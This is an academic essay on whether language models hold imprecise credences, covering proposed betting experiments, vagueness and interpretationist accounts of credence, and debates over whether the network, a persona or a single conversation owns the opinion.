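If the penalty is squared error and the weight on the upper end is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a forecaster with a credal set from 0.30 to 0.60 expects to lose 0.0075 more by reporting "0.45" than by reporting the range. A forecaster with the flat mixture has an exact credence of 0.45 and expects to lose the same extra amount by reporting the range instead. In principle, this score therefore gives the two kinds of forecaster an incentive to report differently.

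Training with this penalty wouldn't teach a model to have a credal set, however. If 45 percent of the events in a group happen and the model can't tell them apart, its average penalty is lowest when it always reports exactly 0.45. Reporting the range raises that average by 0.0075. The theorem applies to an agent that already has a credal set and uses it to judge how well its reports will score, whereas training rewards whatever scores best on actual outcomes.

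### One experiment that combines the tests

A researcher could run these tests on 40 one-time events (such as the harbor's reopening), ten machines with unknown chances, and ten wheels with known chances as controls. Each question would have six wordings, and the model would answer each wording 20 times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation.

The model would first give a range and a point estimate for every event and, separately, for its opposite. These answers determine the tickets. The wheel's chance should be below 0.5 but above both lower probabilities, so for the harbor, with lower probabilities of 0.30 and 0.40, a 45 percent wheel works. The model would then face these choices, in both orders:

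1. The wheel or a ticket on the event.
2. The wheel or a ticket on the opposite event.
3. All three tickets at once.
4. The wheel or a ticket on the event with a five-cent bonus.

For the machines, the model would predict the result of the next press before and after ten greens, and estimate the chance of at least 56 greens in 100 presses.

| Test | Credal set, cautious rule | Flat mixture | Exact chance of 0.45 |
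|---|---|---|---|
| Shares choosing the wheel in choices 1 and 2, added | 200 percent | At most 100 percent | At most 100 percent |
| All three tickets | Wheel | Ticket on staying closed | Ticket on staying closed |
| Ticket on reopening with a five-cent bonus | Wheel | Ticket on reopening | Ticket on reopening |
| Next press after ten greens | Unchanged range if members are stubborn, otherwise higher | 0.55 | 0.45 |
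| At least 56 greens in 100 | Very wide range | 0.17 | 0.02 |

The rewordings matter because asking about staying closed is itself a rewording of the question about reopening. A model might give reopening 42 percent when asked about reopening, and staying closed 43 percent when asked about staying closed. It would then pick the wheel both times, although each estimate is exact. This can happen only if the two estimates add up to 90 percent or less, so the researcher should set aside the wordings in which they do. Offering all three tickets in one prompt is a further check, because the model then sees both outcomes together.

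The three-way choice can also distinguish two rules for acting on a credal set. Every member of the set assigns a probability of at least 0.5 to either reopening or staying closed, so Levi's rule never accepts the 45 percent wheel when all three tickets are available. The cautious rule still selects the wheel ticket because that ticket's lowest value is 45 cents, compared with 30 and 40 cents for the other two.

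Six wordings with 20 runs each give 120 replies per question. If the true shares in the first two choices were 50 percent each, their total would have a standard error of about 6 points, so a total of 120 percent for one event would be hard to explain by chance. If the totals were near 200 percent for uncertain events but at most 100 for the wheels with known chances, exact credences would be a poor explanation of the model's choices. Totals of at most 100 for both would be consistent with a mixture, a single exact credence, or a credal set with a less cautious rule. The machine predictions could then separate the mixture from the exact credence, but if the model works through the textbook formula in its reasoning, its predictions would show only that it can apply the formula.

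## Whether the set of probabilities belongs to the model or to its interpreter

Suppose a researcher's tests all support a set of probabilities from 0.30 to 0.60 for the harbor's reopening. The set may be the model's imprecise opinion. Or each number in it may be an exact credence that describes the model equally well, in which case the set only shows which credences the evidence doesn't rule out.

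### The same choices under two descriptions

In this invented example, a model chooses between a ticket that pays one dollar if the harbor reopens and a ticket on a wheel with a known chance of winning. Its choice sometimes depends on which ticket the prompt lists first.

| Chance on the wheel | Harbor ticket listed first | Wheel ticket listed first |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | Harbor | Harbor |
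| 40 percent | Harbor | Wheel |
| 50 percent | Harbor | Wheel |
| 65 percent | Wheel | Wheel |

In further choices, the model switches to the wheel at 60 percent when the harbor ticket comes first and at 30 percent when the wheel comes first. A credal set from 0.30 to 0.60 explains this. Between those limits, neither ticket is better under every probability in the set, and the model takes whichever comes first.

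An exact credence of 0.45 explains the choices equally well if first place makes a ticket seem 15 cents more valuable. A credence of 0.40 also explains them if first place adds 20 cents to the harbor ticket's apparent value and 10 cents to the wheel ticket's. More generally, any credence $c$ between 0.30 and 0.60 fits the choices if first place adds $0.60 - c$ dollars to the harbor ticket and $c - 0.30$ to the wheel ticket. A researcher who assumes that the model has an exact credence therefore also ends up with every value from 0.30 to 0.60, but as candidates for that one credence.

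Simplicity doesn't favor either description, because the credal set needs two numbers (0.30 and 0.60) and so does the exact credence with an equal bias (0.45 and 0.15). Offering a choice between two wheels with known chances would help decide between the descriptions. If listing order also shifts that choice by 15 cents, the bias is a good explanation. If it doesn't, the exact description needs the extra assumption that the bias affects only bets on the harbor.

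### "Credence" as a vague word

Mahtani's *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* develops an alternative to describing people's beliefs with credal sets. Someone who has to say how likely it is that a neighbor owns a tin of sardines might answer 0.352, but could just as easily have said 0.353 in slightly different circumstances with the same evidence. For the probability that a fair coin lands heads, the answer would always be 0.5. Mahtani has to imagine those other circumstances, but a researcher can produce them for a language model by sending the prompt again, as with the ten harbor estimates between 35 and 50 percent.

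Mahtani compares credences to resting heart rates. A person's heart beats at different rates when they lie in a cool room and when they sit in a warm one, and both count as resting. Their resting heart rate is still above 20 beats per minute and below 200. Mahtani suggests that the person does have a resting heart rate but that its value is vague, and that the same goes for credences.

Mahtani uses supervaluationism, the theory that a sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its vague words exact. On this theory, "The model has exactly one credence in reopening" can be true even though no sentence stating what that credence is would be true. If the model's opinion is instead a credal set with several members, the quoted sentence is false.

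The difference also affects comparisons over time. Suppose the three wordings of the harbor question average 42, 38 and 55 percent before good news about the repairs, and 50, 46 and 63 percent after it. The ranges, 38 to 55 and 46 to 63, overlap, so they don't establish that the model has become more confident. But if each wording is an acceptable way of defining "credence", the credence rises by 8 points under every definition, so "the model became more confident" is true. Mahtani argues that supervaluationism handles such comparisons more simply than credal sets do. A defender of credal sets can get the same result by following each member as it updates. Comparing two different models is harder, because the members of their sets have no natural pairing.

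### Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement

All of this assumes that a model has some state for the word "credence" to describe. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, make three claims about that assumption:

1. Researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally.
2. It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
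3. Even if models have credences, the current methods may not measure them.

In support of the literal reading, they argue that talk of a model's confidence can't be shorthand for token probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. Researchers are also doing more than extracting useful numbers, since many want models to be honest and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated expert.

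Keeling and Street use "credence" to mean a mental state that helps cause behavior. One argument that models have credences is that degrees of confidence would explain some of their abilities, such as finding their way around a space described in text. But learned patterns in language might also explain those abilities. Other researchers have trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true, and the probes do better than chance. The activity therefore contains information about truth, but that information may not function as a belief or come in degrees.

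The third claim covers every measurement used to compare spreads. Keeling and Street object to reported confidence because the software samples each report at random, so whether the model reports its credence correctly depends partly on chance. This shows that a single report is noisy, but it can still be informative. In the harbor example, 80 percent of single answers are "40" or "45", within 3 points of the average of 42.

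Collecting many answers reduces the noise, but the result depends on settings that the user chooses, such as temperature and the threshold $p$ in top-p sampling. Top-p sampling keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to pass $p$. With $p$ at 0.75, only "40" and "45" would remain in the harbor example. The estimates would span 5 points instead of 15, and their standard deviation would fall from 4.0 to 2.4, even though the model is the same.

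Keeling and Street accept that a temperature of 1 and a threshold of 1 are not arbitrary, because these settings preserve the distribution that the model learned in training. They still object that nobody has explained why the frequency of each answer should reflect the model's credence in it. The experiments in which models failed to randomize as instructed strengthen this objection, because the models' answers didn't match even the probabilities given in their prompts.

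An interpreter needs a rule to turn a model's token probabilities into a credence in a claim. Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give different results for the same invented distribution: 0.60 on "Yes", 0.10 on other words for yes, 0.15 on "No", 0.12 on "Probably" and 0.03 on irrelevant words.

| Rule | Credence |
|---|---|
| Probability of "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Probability of all words for yes | 0.70 |
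| The same, divided by the total for yes and no | 0.82 |

They reject the first rule because it ignores "Sure" and "Absolutely", and the second because the totals for yes and no don't add to one. The third rule leaves out "Probably", which expresses an attitude to the claim just as "Yes" does. It is unclear how to combine a 12 percent probability of that word with the confidence the word expresses. A range of 0.60 to 0.82 from these rules would clearly belong to the interpreter, because the model produced only one distribution.

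Any such rule also has to favor one wording of the question, since equivalent wordings can give different token probabilities. Keeling and Street suggest sampling across wordings might help, but they would want an independent reason to think this measures a credence.

There seems to be no published reply that defends the three methods point by point. Later work has mostly been about whether models have beliefs at all, and which part of the system would have them.

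### Credences as the best interpretation

Keeling and Street's doubts depend on the possibility that a model's credence differs from the one a careful observer would attribute to it. Interpretationists deny that this is possible, because they hold that to have a credence is to be best interpreted as having it. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne describes this idea using an ideal interpreter, whose best judgments about a person's beliefs and desires can't be wrong.

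The philosopher Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. The question isn't how anyone could find this out in practice, but how the physical facts settle it. Lewis proposes six principles that a correct interpretation should fit as well as possible. Three of them bear directly on credences:

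- Charity: Karl should believe and desire roughly what he ought to, given his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, which Lewis spells out as maximizing expected utility.
- Manifestation: what he is disposed to say should normally express what he believes.

The other three concern the meanings of Karl's words and how they connect to his attitudes.

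These principles can conflict. Suppose a model writes "42 percent" for the harbor but won't pay more than 30 cents for the ticket. Manifestation favors a credence of 0.42. Rationalization favors 0.30, unless the interpreter also gives the model a strong dislike of risk. The two interpretations might fit the principles equally well overall.

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, calls the best scheme of interpretation "ipso facto correct". If several schemes tie for best, Karl's attitudes are indeterminate wherever those schemes disagree. We could then attribute to him only what all the tied schemes agree on. If the tied schemes for a model give the harbor's reopening every credence from 0.30 to 0.60, they agree on exactly what the members of the credal committee agree on.

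Lewis's interpretations assign exact degrees of belief, so a set of probabilities can arise only when interpretations tie. For an interpretationist who follows Lewis in this, there is no further question about whether the model's own opinion is imprecise.

But an interpreter could also assign the model a credal set. This restores the distinction, because a credal set can be the single best interpretation, or several exact credences can tie for best. If a model chose a 45 percent wheel over a ticket on reopening and also over a ticket on staying closed, its choices would support the credal set, since no exact credence is consistent with both. With the order-dependent choices, the credal set might tie with an exact credence of 0.45 combined with the bias, and then it would be indeterminate even whether the model's opinion is imprecise.

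Lewis accepted that two interpretations could be equally good compromises, each fitting imperfectly, but he doubted that two different interpretations could both fit perfectly. He thought a proof that they could would show "that we have not yet found all the constraints". Language models are more likely to produce ties between imperfect interpretations, because what a model writes often conflicts with what it chooses.

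Keeling and Street's third claim still partly holds on this view. An ideal interpreter can't be wrong about a model's credence, but a researcher who has only ten answers to one wording of a question is far from ideal and can be wrong.

### The realist's answer

Realists hold that credences are real internal states and that a model's answers are only evidence about them. In a hypothetical case, two networks give the same answers to every prompt. One stores a single value near 0.42 and adds noise when it writes. The other stores the limits 0.30 and 0.60 and has no value in between. Realists would say the first has an exact credence and the second an imprecise one, despite their identical answers.

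Lewis could also count this difference, since his physical facts include what goes on inside Karl. But for Lewis, these internal facts matter insofar as they help determine the best overall interpretation, while for the realist they are what a correct interpretation describes.

A researcher could look for such a state by finding internal activity that varies with a model's estimates, then changing it to see what else changes. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for counting an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across topics, and use by the model. For a credence, coherence would require the strengths for reopening and staying closed to add up to one, and use would require the model's bets to change when the researcher changes the representation.

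Finding separate representations of 0.30 and 0.60 wouldn't establish a credal set, because a model with a precise mixture would also have to represent the mixture's width somehow. The researcher would have to check whether the model calculates a weighted average and acts on it.

Both sides still need evidence from behavior. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a model's internal states could have the right kind of content while its behavior is too disorganized for it to have beliefs and desires. DeVita objects instead, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, that interpretationism attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

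### Which system has the opinion?

Whichever view is right, a researcher has to decide what counts as the subject giving the answers. The 30 harbor estimates, ten for each of three wordings, might all come from one subject, the trained network. If the subject is instead the assistant character under one prompt, there are three subjects, and if it is a single run, there are 30.

| System | Subjects | Run-to-run spread | Paraphrase spread | Standard deviation within one subject |
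|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 1 | Variation in one opinion | Variation in one opinion | 9.7 points |
| Assistant under one prompt | 3 | Variation in one opinion | Disagreement among three | 4.2 |
| Single run | 30 | Disagreement among ten per wording | Disagreement among all 30 | None |

The stated range has a standard deviation of 8.7 points. This is close to the spread for the network and about twice the spread for the assistant under one prompt, but it can't be compared with any sampling spread for a single run. If each run is a separate subject, the paraphrase spread of 38 to 55 percent is no more a sign of imprecision than disagreement in a poll of people who each hold exact opinions. A range stated in one run would then be the only direct evidence of an imprecise opinion.

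Lewis noticed a similar problem for Karl. A hardware state in a calculator counts as storing a number because of what it generally does in calculators of that model, even if it does something else in a defective unit. Likewise, Karl's attitudes depend on the best interpretation of his whole kind, so they may also be indeterminate if it is unclear which kind that is. Suppose one harbor run outputs "35 percent". The obvious credence is 0.35 if an interpreter considers the run alone, but if its kind is all runs of the prompt, the best scheme might give every run a credence of 0.42 and treat the 35 as noise.

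Among philosophers, the whole network is the least popular candidate for the owner of the probabilities. It can play many characters, and a prompt that asks for a gloomy harbor master's opinion might produce "15 percent". If that counted as the network's own opinion, anyone could widen its range by prompting for other characters. Keeling and Street (2024) assume that a model's credences would be encoded in its weights. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue instead that the network has no mind but that the characters it plays plausibly do, if interpretationism is true. They leave open whether it is true. On their view, a character in the weights is only a potential mind and becomes an actual one in a conversation.

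This change affects their earlier objection about temperature. The user's settings can only distort credences that are in the weights. But if credences belong to a character that exists in a conversation, the settings help produce that character, and a higher temperature might create one whose opinions really are less stable.

David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties belief-like states to conversations rather than to abstract models or hardware. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider three candidates for the mind strongest: the model as it runs in one conversation, the part of a conversation in which one persona (a stable character, such as the helpful assistant) is active, and the mechanisms behind a persona wherever it appears. On the first two views, 30 new conversations contain at least 30 minds. On the third, the assistant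 is the same mind in all of them, and the paraphrase spread is variation in that mind's opinion.

Beckmann and Butlin argue for the conversation because the model keeps using internal activity from earlier in the text, which carries more than the written words do. They tested this with Qwen3-32B in a conversation where it had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. After they edited only the stored activity from its own earlier turns, it called itself a "language model" every time. Separate conversations share the network's weights and perhaps a prompt, but not this stored activity.

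The case for personas comes partly from other experiments that Beckmann and Butlin review. In one, the internal direction that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from those it treats as false depended on the active persona. If degrees of confidence work the same way, the network has no single degree of confidence about the harbor, although the assistant persona might. When the model played a historical figure, however, its representations of truth stayed largely intact, so the gloomy harbor master's "15 percent" may not reflect any change in what the model represents as likely.

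A researcher could reduce the dependence on this choice by letting the model read the evidence and reason about the harbor once, then copying the conversation and asking a different wording of the question in each copy. Each copy would start from almost identical internal activity. If the averages for the three wordings then agreed within each set of copies, the original paraphrase spread would come from the wordings prompting different reasoning. If they still differed by 17 points, the model would be giving different estimates after the same reasoning, depending on the wording. Someone who counts each run as a separate subject could describe this as disagreement between subjects only by treating each copy as a new subject from the moment it splits off.
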